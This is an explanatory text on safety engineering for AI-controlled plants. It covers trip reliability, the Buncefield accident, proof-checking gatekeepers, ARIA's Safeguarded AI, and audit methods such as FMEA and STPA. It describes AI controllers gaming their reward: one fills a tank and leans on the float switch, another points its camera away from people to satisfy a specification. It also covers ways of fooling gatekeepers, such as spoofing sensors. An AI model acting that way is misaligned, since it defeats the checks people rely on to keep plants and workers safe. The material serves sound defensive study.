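One float switch with a 0.01 probability of failing on demand is on the border between SIL 1 and SIL 2. Two independent switches would be in the range for SIL 3, but if they share a tenth of their failures, they drop to SIL 2. If both switches act through a single relay, the whole function drops to SIL 1.

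These calculations cover random hardware failures. They also assume that every test finds any failure and leaves the device in working order, neither of which was true at Buncefield.

### How the tank at Buncefield overflowed

On the evening of 10 December 2005, petrol began to flow into Tank 912, which could hold 6 million litres. At 3:05 the next morning, the level gauge stuck. The control room screen showed a constant level while the tank kept filling, so none of the gauge's three alarms sounded. An independent switch higher up should have closed the valves on the incoming pipelines, but it also failed. By 5:37, petrol was spilling from vents in the roof. The vapour exploded shortly after 6:00, when more than 250,000 litres had escaped. The explosion injured over 40 people but killed no one, and the fire lasted five days.

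The independent switch had a test lever that had to be padlocked in the working position. The installers seem to have thought the padlock was only there to prevent tampering, so they left it off. Without it, the lever could stay in the position that disabled the switch after a test, or fall into it later. The yearly test makes the switch more reliable in the float-switch calculation, but at Buncefield a test could disable a working switch.

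People at the depot also kept tanks in use when they knew the switches were broken. They knew by the first week of April 2004 that the previous switch on Tank 912 was not working, but nobody replaced it until 1 July. If the float switch in the example were out of action for three months, its probability of failure that year would be about 1 in 4 instead of 1 in 100.

The gauge had stuck 14 times in the three months before the explosion. Later versions of the gauging system could sound an alarm if the level stayed constant while fuel was flowing in, but the depot did not have this feature. The model test for runtime checkers uses the same idea.

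The supervisors sometimes let the level pass the "high" alarm and, when storage space was short, the "high-high" alarm too. The COMAH Competent Authority concluded that they "relied on the alarms to control the filling process". When the gauge stuck, the only protection left was the switch, and nobody knew it was disabled.

### When an AI relies on the trip

An AI can come to rely on a trip just as it can on a safety filter. If a fuller tank earns a higher reward, the AI may keep filling the tank and rely on the float switch to stop the pump. Each time someone draws liquid off, the AI refills the tank and trips the switch again.

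If demands are rare, the accident rate is the rate of demands multiplied by the probability of failure on demand. With one demand in 10 years and a switch that fails 1 time in 100, the tank overflows about once in 1,000 years. If demands are frequent, the accident rate cannot exceed the safeguard's own failure rate, according to Lundteigen and Rausand's *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability*. The switch fails only once in 50 years, so even with daily demands the tank can't overflow more often than that on average. The formula for rare demands would wrongly predict more than three overflows a year.

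For one switch with a yearly test and demands at random times, the figures are as follows.

| How often the level reaches the switch | Average time between overflows |
|---|---|
| Once in 10 years | 1,000 years |
| Once a year | 140 years |
| Once a month | 55 years |
| Every day | 50 years |

The yearly test hardly helps if the switch has to act every day, because the tank overflows at the first filling after the switch fails, long before the next test. The AI has made overflows 20 times as frequent, although each trip looks like a success. In effect, the switch has become the normal controller, and the tank no longer has a separate trip to back it up.

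IEC 61508 sets the boundary between rare and frequent demands at one a year. Lundteigen and Rausand question why it lies exactly there, and the table shows that the change is gradual. Designers can plan for frequent demands. A robot's guard door, for example, may open dozens of times a day, and they choose its switch accordingly. The danger arises when engineers choose a device for rare demands and an AI then changes how often it has to act.

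Engineers can prevent this by treating each trip as a failure of the AI, even if nothing spilled. They can lower the reward for commands that lead to a trip, limit the AI's target level to well below 1.85 m, and count the trips to check that they remain rare. If they want the float switch to end each filling, they need a second, independent switch above it.

### Processes with no safe "off"

Cutting the power makes the tank safe, but not a drone in flight or a reactor that generates its own heat. Engineers therefore choose a safe state for each part of a reactor. When the power fails, one spring can open the cooling-water valve, another can close the valve that feeds in chemicals, and a battery or diesel generator can keep the cooling pump running. A drone's last safeguard can be a parachute with its own battery and trigger, if the drone is high enough for it to open.

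A robot arm can stop in several ways. The simplest is to cut the power immediately, but a heavy arm may then coast on or drop its load. The drives, if they are still working, can instead bring the arm to rest before the power goes off. The arm can also stop with its power on, so that it keeps holding its load. None of these is always right. For example, holding still is sensible when the arm is carrying a heavy crate, but dangerous when it has pinned someone against a wall.

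Unnecessary trips carry risks too. If a railway's signalling system shuts down for no good reason, staff have to direct the trains by hand. Lundteigen and Rausand point out that this makes mistakes more likely, such as letting two trains into the same section.

For many plants, the best response to a faulty AI is to keep running under a simpler controller. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) calls for a way to return every AI-enabled process to conventional automation or manual control. It also warns that people who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills to run the plant by hand. A manual fallback therefore needs regular practice, just as a float switch needs regular testing.

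Stopping is hardest when a robot is halfway through a task. Suppose an arm is pouring acid from a bottle when an operator withdraws its permission. If the arm freezes, the acid keeps pouring, so it has to tilt the bottle back and put it down before it stops. This *exit* has to work even if the AI is the reason for stopping. A simple program, rather than the AI, should therefore carry out the exit, using a prepared sequence for each stage of the task.

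Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, notes that existing standards for batch processes and packaging machines may define some exits, but recommends checking that they cover every case. Withdrawing permission is different from detecting a hazard, because the robot may be doing something safe that it is no longer allowed to do. Gill-Lakhowal suggests withdrawing permission at random points in the task and comparing what the robot does with the approved plan. Engineers should also record how quickly the withdrawal reaches the motors.

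Random tests can miss a brief danger. If the bottle is in an awkward position for 1% of the task, it takes about 300 random stops to have a 95% chance of hitting that moment. It is therefore better to aim some tests at moments that look risky. Large robot models make the problem worse because they can attempt tasks that nobody has divided into stages. The safest course is to keep the robot from starting a new task near people or dangerous materials until someone has worked out and tested the exits for it.

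### Should AI perform safety functions?

Michael Bearman argues in EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* (2026) that AI can make warehouses more efficient but should not be responsible for safety. There are good reasons to agree. A technician can test a float switch completely in a few minutes because it has only one function, whereas a neural network can fail on a combination of inputs that nobody has tried, and retraining it can introduce new failures. If AI also controls the machine, the same unusual lighting or unfamiliar object might cause errors in both the controller and the safety system, which would be a common-cause failure.

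The testing required also grows quickly with the grade. By the rule of 3/n, it takes 300,000 hours without a dangerous failure to show with 95% confidence that a frequently used function meets SIL 1. A hundred robots could complete this in about four months. SIL 2 would take them more than three years, and SIL 3 the 34 years calculated earlier for a hundred tanks. Testing alone could therefore support an AI safety function at SIL 1, but hardly at the higher grades.

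The case for AI-based sensing is that some dangers are hard to detect without it. A light curtain, which stops a machine when something interrupts its beams, cannot distinguish a hand from a workpiece. It works well at the entrance to a robot cell, but it would stop the robot constantly if people and robots handled the same parts. *Autonomy Demands Safety* (Stackpole, 2026) describes how AI is helping safety systems handle this closer, less predictable contact. Excluding AI from safety functions altogether could leave no protection against dangers that only a camera and a neural network can recognise.

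Safety depends heavily on whether the AI adds to the conventional safeguards or replaces them. An AI camera can be connected so that it can stop the robot but never start it or override another safeguard. False alarms would still interrupt work.

Suppose a conventional guard fails to protect someone on 1 demand in 100, and an AI camera on 1 in 10, which is too often even for SIL 1. If their failures are independent, both fail on only 1 demand in 1,000, so adding the camera cuts failures of protection tenfold. If the factory then removes the guard because the camera seems to work well, protection fails on 1 demand in 10, ten times as often as with the guard alone.

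## Machines that would refuse any command lacking a proof

Interlocks and runtime checkers apply rules that engineers wrote in advance. They block any command that breaks a rule, even if it would be safe for a reason the engineers didn't think of. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose a more flexible device that carries out any command that comes with a machine-checked proof that it meets a safety specification, and refuses all others.

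Whoever wants the command carried out, usually an AI, has to find the proof. The device only has to check it, which is much easier. Metamath, a formal language for mathematics, has a checker that is 300 lines long. People therefore need to understand only the checker and the specification, not the AI or its proof. They don't need to trust the AI either, because even a very clever AI can't produce a valid proof of a false claim.

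Tegmark, a physicist, and Omohundro, an AI researcher, want drones, DNA synthesis machines and the chips that run AI, as well as factory machines, to refuse any command that lacks a proof. Neither a hostile AI nor a person misusing AI could then make them do harm.

### Proof-carrying code and compliant hardware

A proof can accompany a whole program instead of a single command. George Necula proposed this idea, *proof-carrying code*, in the 1990s. The tank's network, for example, could arrive with a proof that it obeys the rule u ≤ 2.00 - x at every level. The device would check the proof once and then run the network without checking each command.

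Tegmark and Omohundro doubt that large neural networks will ever carry such proofs, because their inner workings are too messy. They would use a network to learn a task and another AI to translate what the network learned into ordinary code. The tank's two-neuron network would become a single line. Translating a model with billions of weights is much harder, and the paper lists it among the unsolved problems.

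*Provably compliant hardware*, the physical side of the proposal, runs only code, or carries out only commands, that meet its specification. Secure hardware also enforces rules on who may change the specification. In the tank, these rules would stop the AI or a single careless engineer from raising the permitted level to 2.05 m.

The hardware also has to withstand physical tampering. It holds secret cryptographic keys, which it uses to sign messages so that other equipment can tell they are genuine. If its sensors detect signs of tampering, such as changes in temperature, pressure or electric fields, the device erases its keys, so a stolen or opened device can no longer command anything. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest that a laboratory could similarly destroy dangerous materials when someone breaks in. They acknowledge that an attacker could trigger such a response on purpose to disable the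 equipment.

### One command, step by step

Suppose the tank's valves obey only commands signed by a sealed box, the *gatekeeper*. The level gauge reads 1.90 m and can be wrong by 0.02 m either way. Surges can change the level by up to 0.02 m per step, and the valves respond at once. One command would then pass through the box as follows:

1. The gauge sends the box a signed reading, marked with the number of the current step.
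2. The AI proposes a rise of 0.05 m and attaches a proof.
3. The box writes out the claim that the proof has to establish: for every level from 1.88 m to 1.92 m and every surge within the limits, the next level is at most 2.00 m. If the AI wrote the claim itself, it could prove something true but irrelevant.
4. The box checks the proof line by line. This one only has to add three upper limits, 1.92 + 0.05 + 0.02 = 1.99.
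5. The box signs the command and the step number, and the valves carry it out.

Without the step number, someone could record a signed command to raise the level by 0.10 m, issued when the tank was at 1.20 m, and replay it when the tank was at 1.95 m.

If the AI proposes a rise of 0.10 m instead, the level could reach 2.04 m. The claim is then false, so no valid proof exists and the box refuses the command. It then orders full draining, which engineers have already proved safe for every level up to the brim. It does the same if the AI takes too long. If someone opens the box and it erases its key, the valves receive no signed commands, so they need springs that shut the inlet and open the drain. A drone would instead need a second controller with its own key.

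A safety filter would protect the tank just as well, because the rule is so short. Demanding a proof is more useful when the reason a command is safe is long and hard to find. For example, an AI might plan an unusual movement for a robot arm and supply an invariant that nobody had thought of. The device could accept the plan even if its designers hadn't foreseen it, provided the device can check the proof in time.

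### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a wider family of such designs. Tegmark and Omohundro are among the co-authors. Every design in the family has three parts:

- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world
- a *safety specification*, which states which effects are acceptable
- a *verifier*, which shows how far the AI, or each of its outputs, meets the specification according to the world model.

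The world model is a plant model, but it may have to cover much more than the process being controlled. For a medical AI, it would include the human body. A gatekeeper puts the three parts between the AI and the world, so that nothing the AI proposes takes effect unless it passes the verifier's check.

The guarantee can be weaker than a complete proof. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10, with improvised tests at level 1 and sound limits on the probability of failure at level 9, and count only levels 8 to 10 as strong guarantees. They also rank world models, placing a simulator that nobody can see inside at level 1 and a causal model that human experts have fully audited at level 3.

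The approach requires people to understand the AI's surroundings instead of the AI itself, and Dalrymple and colleagues argue that this may be much easier. They point out that the rules of chess are simpler than a strategy for playing it well, but admit that the relative difficulty may differ from one field to another.

Tegmark and Omohundro go further and argue that nothing weaker than proof can keep a very capable AI under control. They rely on Gödel's completeness theorem, under which a statement has a proof if it is true in every situation that fits the assumptions. Since a computer also has a finite number of states, they reason that a safety property with no proof can be violated, and that a hostile AI may well find out how. But the theorem guarantees only that a proof exists, and the shortest one may be too long for anyone to find. It also applies to the formal description of a machine,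 which the real machine may not match.

The case for putting such a device on real equipment rests on four premises:

1. The world model is accurate enough.
2. The specification captures the harm.
3. Someone can find the proofs at an acceptable cost.
4. The device as built matches the device as proved.

### An accurate enough world model

Andrew Dickson, a critic of the proposal, objects that physics, chemistry and biology are far from having complete sets of symbolic rules. Omohundro replies that the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity together give a complete account of everyday conditions. Engineers have formal models of fluids, structures and circuits, and some researchers are already translating such models into Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs.

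Other critics accept that the fundamental laws may be complete but doubt that anyone can calculate much from them. Someone who knew only quantum field theory, and had never seen an experiment with water, could not predict how water freezes under pressure. Engineers instead use approximations that work for one application, adjust them to fit measurements, and build in large margins for whatever they left out. Defenders answer that engineers usually know what an approximation omits and can do a more exact calculation when in doubt.

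This objection hardly matters for the tank, because engineers don't need particle physics to find out how fast a pump fills it. They can measure the largest surge and add a margin. The objection is much stronger for a living body. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves say that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells that must be observed.

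One of their answers is to include uncertainty in the world model, which weakens the guarantee accordingly. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof about n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 - ε)ⁿ. For the tank, an error rate of one in a million steps gives a probability of at least 99% over a day but only about 4% over a year.

Nobody can predict exactly what a person will do, so the proposal is to list everything a person might do and require the system to be safe in every case. This is sound if the list is complete, but it can leave a robot near people with almost no movements that anyone can prove safe.

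They also suggest watching for observations that contradict the model and switching to a backup controller when one appears. The model test for the jammed level sensor works this way. This approach would not help with harm that appears only years later, such as that from a slow poison.

Finally, they argue that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model merely makes them explicit. This is a good answer to anyone who prefers testing, which relies on future conditions resembling the test. They also argue, less convincingly, that accurate world models must be possible because the AI systems people fear most would be able to carry out complicated plans reliably. But such an AI might make its predictions with billions of weights that nobody can read, or try something, watch the result and adjust, and neither approach would give engineers a model they could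 audit.

If nobody can write the world model by hand, an AI may have to learn it from data. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues for learned models that people can analyse formally, and points to early methods for measuring how far such a model departs from the system it represents. But Yu (2026) warns in *Towards Safe World Models* that accurate predictions alone do not make a world model safe, because mistakes in observation, memory or planning can still lead to unsafe decisions.

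### A specification that captures the harm

The difficulty is clearest with DNA synthesisers, machines that make DNA to order. Tegmark and Omohundro want them to refuse to run without a proof of safety, which could mean two very different things.

| | Tank | Synthesiser that checks a list | Synthesiser that judges harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | Level, surges and sensor error | The order and the list | How any sequence could affect people |
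| Specification | The level never exceeds 2.00 m | No order matches an entry on the list | No agreed formula |
| Proof | Add three numbers | Compare the order with every entry | Cannot begin |

Engineers could prove that a synthesiser compares every order with a list of forbidden sequences and rejects any match. Dalrymple and colleagues list a synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens as one of the easy early projects. But the proof covers only the listed sequences, so experts still have to decide what belongs on the list, and the machine would accept a harmful sequence that nobody had listed.

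Dalrymple and colleagues also describe a more ambitious system that would check whether the risk of a sequence being used harmfully stays below a cautious limit. It would need a model of how molecular structure relates to disease and a way to quantify that relationship. The system could instead accept only sequences that experts have already approved. Compliance with that rule would be easy to prove, but the rule would shut out most new research.

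One critic compares the problem to software. A programmer can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions at once. It is much harder to prove that the program will never trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database through a series of ordinary requests, because the specification would have to describe every other system the program might affect. The critic thinks proofs about DNA would be harder still, because computers at least follow exact rules.

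Tegmark and Omohundro anticipated part of this objection. They say it is not too early to start, because specifications that are easy to write already have great value. One such specification is that nobody can log in without valid credentials. Others are that a chip runs AI only in a permitted place, stops working after a fixed date, or needs a steady supply of digital tokens from a regulator.

Omohundro has since described his aim more narrowly. When asked whether he could prove that something like a human brain would always act safely, he said he was concentrating on protecting infrastructure against attacks by AI. A critic pointed out that a hostile AI could build its own equipment outside the protected infrastructure. Omohundro agreed that this could be a huge problem. He expects the risk to be greatest in the years before every AI runs on proved systems.

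The two sides therefore largely agree about lists, keys and passwords, but disagree about how much of the danger such simple specifications can cover. In a factory, they may cover most of it, since limits on level, pressure and distance already prevent many accidents. For a household robot, Dalrymple and colleagues' own example of a specification includes "ensuring no harm comes to humans", which nobody has expressed as a formula.

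Replacing harm with something measurable creates another problem. If a robot must stop whenever its camera detects a person nearby, an AI with a strong incentive to finish its work might learn to keep the camera pointed away from people, and its proof would still be valid. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that such substitutes tend to fail when a capable AI is optimising against them.

They expect AI to help by suggesting and criticising specifications and finding cases where two versions disagree, but people would still have to approve the result. Ammann, another co-author, directs a British research programme on these methods and writes in its plan, *Safeguarded AI*, that as AI takes over the proofs, trust becomes concentrated in the specifications and assumptions. If an AI slipped a loophole into a specification, the proof checker would not detect it, because it has nothing to compare the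 specification with.

### Proofs at an acceptable cost

The best-known example of how much work formal verification used to take is seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core program that controls everything else on a computer). According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying its 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or 23 lines of proof for each line of code.

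Omohundro accepted that the rarity of such projects was some evidence of serious obstacles, but expected AI to remove them. He reported that several experts thought that by 2026 AI would prove theorems as well as people with doctorates. He also argued that engineers can design new programs to be easy to verify, so they don't have to verify arbitrary ones. This was his reply to the common objection that no method can decide whether an arbitrary program is safe.

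In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic and Theorem, a formal-methods company, showed how much easier it had become to produce proofs about software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its AI model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs cover 239 test programs, each of which feeds data into one of the libraries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the proofs rule out crashes, memory errors and failed internal checks for all inputs under 64 megabytes, on a modelled computer. The proofs run to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026).

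| | seL4 | Anthropic and Theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Software | One kernel | 123 libraries |
| Lines of proof | 200,000 | About 180 million |
| What the proofs show | The kernel does what its specification describes | The test programs do not crash |
| Who wrote the proofs | Experts, over 20 person-years | Claude |

At the seL4 team's pace, 180 million lines would have taken 18,000 person-years. The saving is probably smaller, because machine-written proofs can be longer than necessary, and proving that a program doesn't crash establishes much less than proving that it does what it should. Even so, an AI has now done far more of this work than any team of experts could have attempted. Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that earlier testing had missed.

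Claude can work without close supervision because mistakes in a proof are harmless. The checker rejects any invalid proof and the AI has to try again, as Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction*, a forecast that AI would bring formal verification into the mainstream.

The project also didn't have to write specifications from scratch, which is the hardest part of the job, because programmers had already written tests that feed each library large numbers of random inputs. OpenNET describes how the project automatically turned these tests into formal claims about every input up to the size limit. Robots have no comparable set of tests that define what it means not to hurt someone.

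Making proofs easier to produce therefore does little to improve the specification or the world model. Even if an AI could prove anything about the tank without effort, somebody would still have to measure the largest surge. Companies that use AI for verification already see the work shifting. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) say in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck has moved to specifications, models and the choice of assumptions. Their employer sells help with these tasks, but other evidence points the same way. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that the definitions people had to check by hand were harder to write than the proofs. Much of the time went into making Claude's definitions readable.

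It is also unclear how much easier proofs about physical control loops will become to produce. The Anthropic project verified ordinary programs, which follow exact rules. Ammann writes that proving directly that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may be infeasible. She hopes instead to train certificates such as Lyapunov functions, which are hard to find but much easier to check.

### A device that matches its proof

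A proof about a device's design does not rule out every attack on the physical device. Dalrymple and colleagues note that people have broken into formally verified systems through the physical properties of their hardware. In the Rowhammer attack, repeatedly reading the same memory cells changes the contents of neighbouring cells, although no program has written to them. Tegmark and Omohundro mention a chip with a hidden capacitor, which charges each time the chip carries out a rare instruction and eventually opens a back door.

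They propose extending the proofs downwards, from programs to processors and then to sensors and motors, with a separate mathematical model and proof for each part. They also call for protected factories and for parts that are easy to inspect. These are research goals, and the paper presents no finished device that meets them. They accept that an attacker with enough energy can probably destroy any hardware.

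The sensors are an easier target than the chip. Suppose someone lifts the tank's level gauge out of the liquid and hangs it in a half-full bucket. The gauge signs its readings as before, the gatekeeper checks valid proofs about them, and the tank overflows. Nobody has opened the box, so it does not erase its keys. A signature shows which gauge sent a reading, but not what the gauge was measuring. Tegmark and Omohundro recommend comparing several sensors, which would catch this trick unless someone moved all of them. Because misleading readings can get past the gatekeeper, the tank would still need its float switch.

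In HACMS, a research programme of the American defence agency DARPA, seL4 and other verified software nevertheless withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, according to Ammann. One of the test vehicles was a helicopter that can carry a crew. This is good evidence that verification can keep intruders out of a vehicle's software, but not that the vehicle will fly safely.

Proofs that take less work to produce help with one part of this premise. If a proof concerns the source code that programmers write, a bug in the compiler, which translates that code for the processor, can make the proof worthless. Claude's proofs avoid this problem because they concern the compiled code. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a proof that covers the behaviour of a complete program from start to finish on x86, the type of processor in most desktop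 computers. Both results still depend on a model of the processor, and neither covers problems outside the computer, such as a gauge in a bucket.

### What ARIA has delivered for physical systems

The largest attempt to build such gatekeepers was Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder. Its original plan, from early 2024, was to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should act on the world only through gatekeepers.

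That is no longer the goal. In November 2025 the agency stopped a planned phase that would have trained specialised AI for the work, because it now expected ordinary AI models to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway (ARIA, 2025). The programme moved the £18 million set aside for that phase into tools for modelling and proof, and cancelled a second round of funding for *cyber-physical* applications, in which software controls or plans physical processes. In a revised plan of May 2026, Ammann says that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

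ARIA's programme web page, *Safeguarded AI*, gives a further reason. The agency had assumed that developers might not make the riskiest AI models openly available, but now considers this false. That weakens gatekeepers as a global defence, because anyone can run an open model without one. It matters much less for a single factory, whose owner decides which commands its valves accept.

The results for physical systems are modest so far. ARIA is letting its first round of cyber-physical projects finish and may extend a few of them. The one it describes in detail is about medicine supply chains. A team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply-chain processes and identified promising uses. The team is now building and testing systems with industrial partners. The work could help medicines arrive on time, but it deals with logistics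 rather than the control of valves or motors. ARIA does not report that any machine in regular use has a gatekeeper.

The programme now puts cybersecurity first, with £22 million for eight projects that range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on Android devices. Ammann still intends to move on to physical systems as the tools improve, and she lists industrial process control, water treatment and robots that work around people among the possible uses. She describes a design for these systems that combines a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller, with a certificate for the behaviour of all three together. The programme ends in late 2027, and Ammann has not decided whether to open another call for applications before then.

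## Auditing how an AI-controlled system can fail

A proof or a gatekeeper protects only against dangers that somebody wrote into the specification. In a *failure-mode audit*, an auditor looks for anything that could cause harm, including dangers that the specification left out.

The tank's specification limits only the liquid level. Suppose the drain empties into a pit that a cleaner enters once a month. When the runtime checker overrides the AI and drains the tank at the full rate, caustic liquid pours into the pit whether or not the cleaner is inside. The command satisfies u ≤ 2.00 - x, so every proof and checker described so far would allow it. An auditor who followed the drainpipe would find this hazard in minutes.

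Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, criticises AI developers for treating a system as safe if it does what they intended. Safety engineers also look for harm that a system causes while meeting its specification. She recommends starting by describing the conditions in which the AI is meant to work, called its *operational design domain*. For the tank, these would include the liquid, the largest surge and the people who may be nearby. A general-purpose model has no such description, and Khlaaf argues that its many possible uses make its risks intractable to assess.

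### Part by part

In *failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA), analysts go through a system part by part and identify how each part can fail, what each failure would cause, and what would reveal or limit it.

| Part | How it fails | Effect | What reveals or limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level sensor | Jams at 1.20 m | The network keeps filling | Comparing successive readings; float switch |
| Level sensor | Jams at 1.80 m | The tank runs dry | Comparing successive readings |
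| Drain valve | Sticks shut | The level cannot fall after a surge | The reading stays high during draining |
| Float switch | Jams | None until the level reaches 1.85 m | Yearly test |
| Network | Gives a wrong command | Anything from slow filling to an overflow | Runtime checker |

FMEA works well for the sensor, which can break in only a few ways, each at a rate its maker can measure. The row for the network is much less useful because it doesn't show which inputs lead to a wrong command. A network doesn't wear out, and it gives the same wrong command whenever it receives the same inputs. Khlaaf calls such failures systematic, because only a change in the design removes them. She considers FMEA and fault trees unsuitable for AI because engineers developed them for parts that fail at random.

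*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adapts FMEA by replacing the vague "wrong command" with more specific problems, including mislabelled training data, misleading shortcuts the model has learned, and staff who trust the AI too readily. Each has typical causes, warning signs and controls. An auditor can then ask better questions, such as whether the training data included levels above 1.8 m, but still needs a verifier or a search to find the level at which the network goes wrong.

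Because FMEA usually considers one failure at a time, it can also miss combinations like the stuck gauge and disabled switch at Buncefield.

### Backwards from the accident

A *fault tree* starts with an accident and works back to the combinations of events that could cause it. The tank overflows if something keeps filling it and either the float switch or its relay fails to stop the pump. The tank could keep filling because the sensor jams at a low reading, the inlet valve sticks open, or the network gives wrong commands.

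Engineers add the rates of alternative causes and multiply the sum by the probability that the safeguard fails. Suppose the sensor and the valve each fail in this way once in 20 years, so the safeguard is needed 0.1 times a year. The switch and the relay each fail 1 time in 100 when needed, which gives the safeguard a failure probability of about 0.02. The tank then overflows about 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002 times a year, or once in 500 years.

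This figure leaves out the network, because nobody has a failure rate for it. It also assumes that the switch is rarely needed. If the network has come to depend on the switch every day, the tank overflows about once in 25 years, because the switch and the relay each fail once in 50 years. The tree covers only the overflow, so it leaves out the accident involving the cleaner in the pit.

### Unsafe commands

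*System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA) examines commands instead of broken parts. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) defines an *unsafe control action* as one that leads to a hazard in a particular context and a worst-case environment. It distinguishes four types, all of which can occur in the tank.

| Type | Example in the tank |
|---|---|
| Not given | The controller does not drain at 1.99 m, and a surge adds 0.02 m |
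| Wrongly given | It drains while the cleaner is in the pit |
| Mistimed | With slow valves, it commands +0.10 m at 1.85 m before an earlier +0.10 m has taken effect |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | It fills at the full rate from 1.85 m for 20 seconds instead of 10 |

The analyst then looks for reasons the controller might do this, such as a jammed sensor or a missing signal that someone is in the pit. Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to list an unsafe action even if a safeguard should catch it, because the safeguard may fail.

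STPA can find accidents in which nothing breaks. When the Mars Polar Lander extended its legs, the movement caused its sensors to falsely signal a touchdown. This was normal for the sensors, but the software's requirements didn't mention it, so the software shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

According to Leveson and Thomas, STPA has found every cause that older methods found in every comparison so far, and many more, at lower cost. They developed and teach the method, so this claim needs independent confirmation. They also describe the four types as provably complete, but that applies only to the types, and analysts still have to think of specific cases such as the cleaner. Analysts can also get stuck when looking for causes, so *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal procedure that helps reviewers find gaps.

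Explaining why a trained network would give an unsafe command is difficult because the network has no readable logic to inspect. In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) use experiments instead. They trained a simulated delivery drone by reinforcement learning for 20 million steps and divided its mission into take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing. They then tested how well it flew around a tree, with 20 runs at each wind speed.

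| Wind (m/s) | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 2.25 | 100% |
| 4.5 | 95% |
| 9 | 55% |
| 18 | 40% |

A cluster of three trees reduced the success rate to 90% even without wind. The drone failed mainly because it steered too weakly, though in medium wind it sometimes steered too strongly. Senczyszyn and colleagues concluded that the drone is safe to deploy in winds of up to 4.5 m/s with obstacles like those in training.

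The data don't support such a firm conclusion. One failure in 20 runs shows, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 22%. Even with 20 successes in 20 runs, the rate could be as high as 14%. In calm air, the drone also came closer to the tree than the required 0.25 m in runs that counted as successes. The study is more convincing as a way to find weaknesses, since it identified the condition that causes trouble and the kind of mistake the drone makes. The team then added training stages at each wind level, but left the results of that training to future work.

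### Searching for failures automatically

Senczyszyn and colleagues tested a fixed grid of conditions. They list eight kinds of disturbance, including sensor noise, slow motors and fog. Five levels of each would give 390,625 combinations, and testing each combination 20 times would take almost 8 million runs.

*Falsification* uses an optimisation program to choose each test based on the results so far. The program needs a score for how close each run came to failure, which for the tank can be the smallest gap between the level and the brim. Suppose the simulator leaves out the float switch to test the controller alone. The tank starts at 1.60 m, each surge can add or remove up to 0.06 m, and a run lasts 50 steps. Random surges mostly cancel out and would almost never cause an overflow. The optimiser finds that a surge of 0.06 m at the first step raises the highest level to 1.61 m, and another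 at the second step raises it to 1.62 m. Continuing this way, it finds an overflow at the 41st step.

However, 41 maximum surges in a row may be too unlikely to matter. *Adaptive stress testing* looks for the most likely failure. As *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) explains, a second AI learns by reinforcement which disturbances to apply, without access to the internals of the system under test. It earns a higher reward for more probable failures. In an early use, the method found the most likely ways for aircraft to collide despite a prototype collision-avoidance system.

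Suppose a surge of 0.06 m in the tank has a 1 in 100 chance of happening at each step, and the sensor has a 1 in a million chance of jamming. The 41 surges together then have a probability of 10⁻⁸². If the tank starts at 1.00 m instead, a sensor that jams at 1.20 m causes an overflow in this simulator without any other unlikely event, so adaptive stress testing should report the jam.

Neither method gives the total probability of failure. Importance sampling can estimate it, and so can *multilevel splitting*, which breaks a rare accident into less rare stages. Suppose 10 of 1,000 simulated runs reach 1.70 m. The program starts 1,000 new runs from those ten states and counts how many reach 1.80 m, then does the same for 1.90 m and 2.00 m. If 1 run in 100 reaches the next level at each of the four stages, the probability of an overflow is 0.01⁴, or 1 in 100 million. This takes 4,000 runs, whereas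 ordinary simulation would need about a billion to produce ten overflows. Like importance sampling, splitting depends on the simulator's probabilities, and it works poorly for accidents that happen without warning.

Detailed simulators are slow, and simple ones can mislead. In three case studies of automated driving, *SimFusion* (2026) combined the two and found 2.1 times as many failures as a search with the detailed simulator alone. A search with only the simple simulator ran the most tests but found the fewest failures.

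A failure found in simulation may also never occur in reality. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) counts a failure as genuine only if it occurs in three different simulators, though all three could share the same mistake. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) uses a few tests of the target system to learn which simulated failures to trust. On driving, robot-arm and four-legged-robot tasks, this method found up to twice as many failures as random sampling and other adaptive methods.

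### When a search finds nothing

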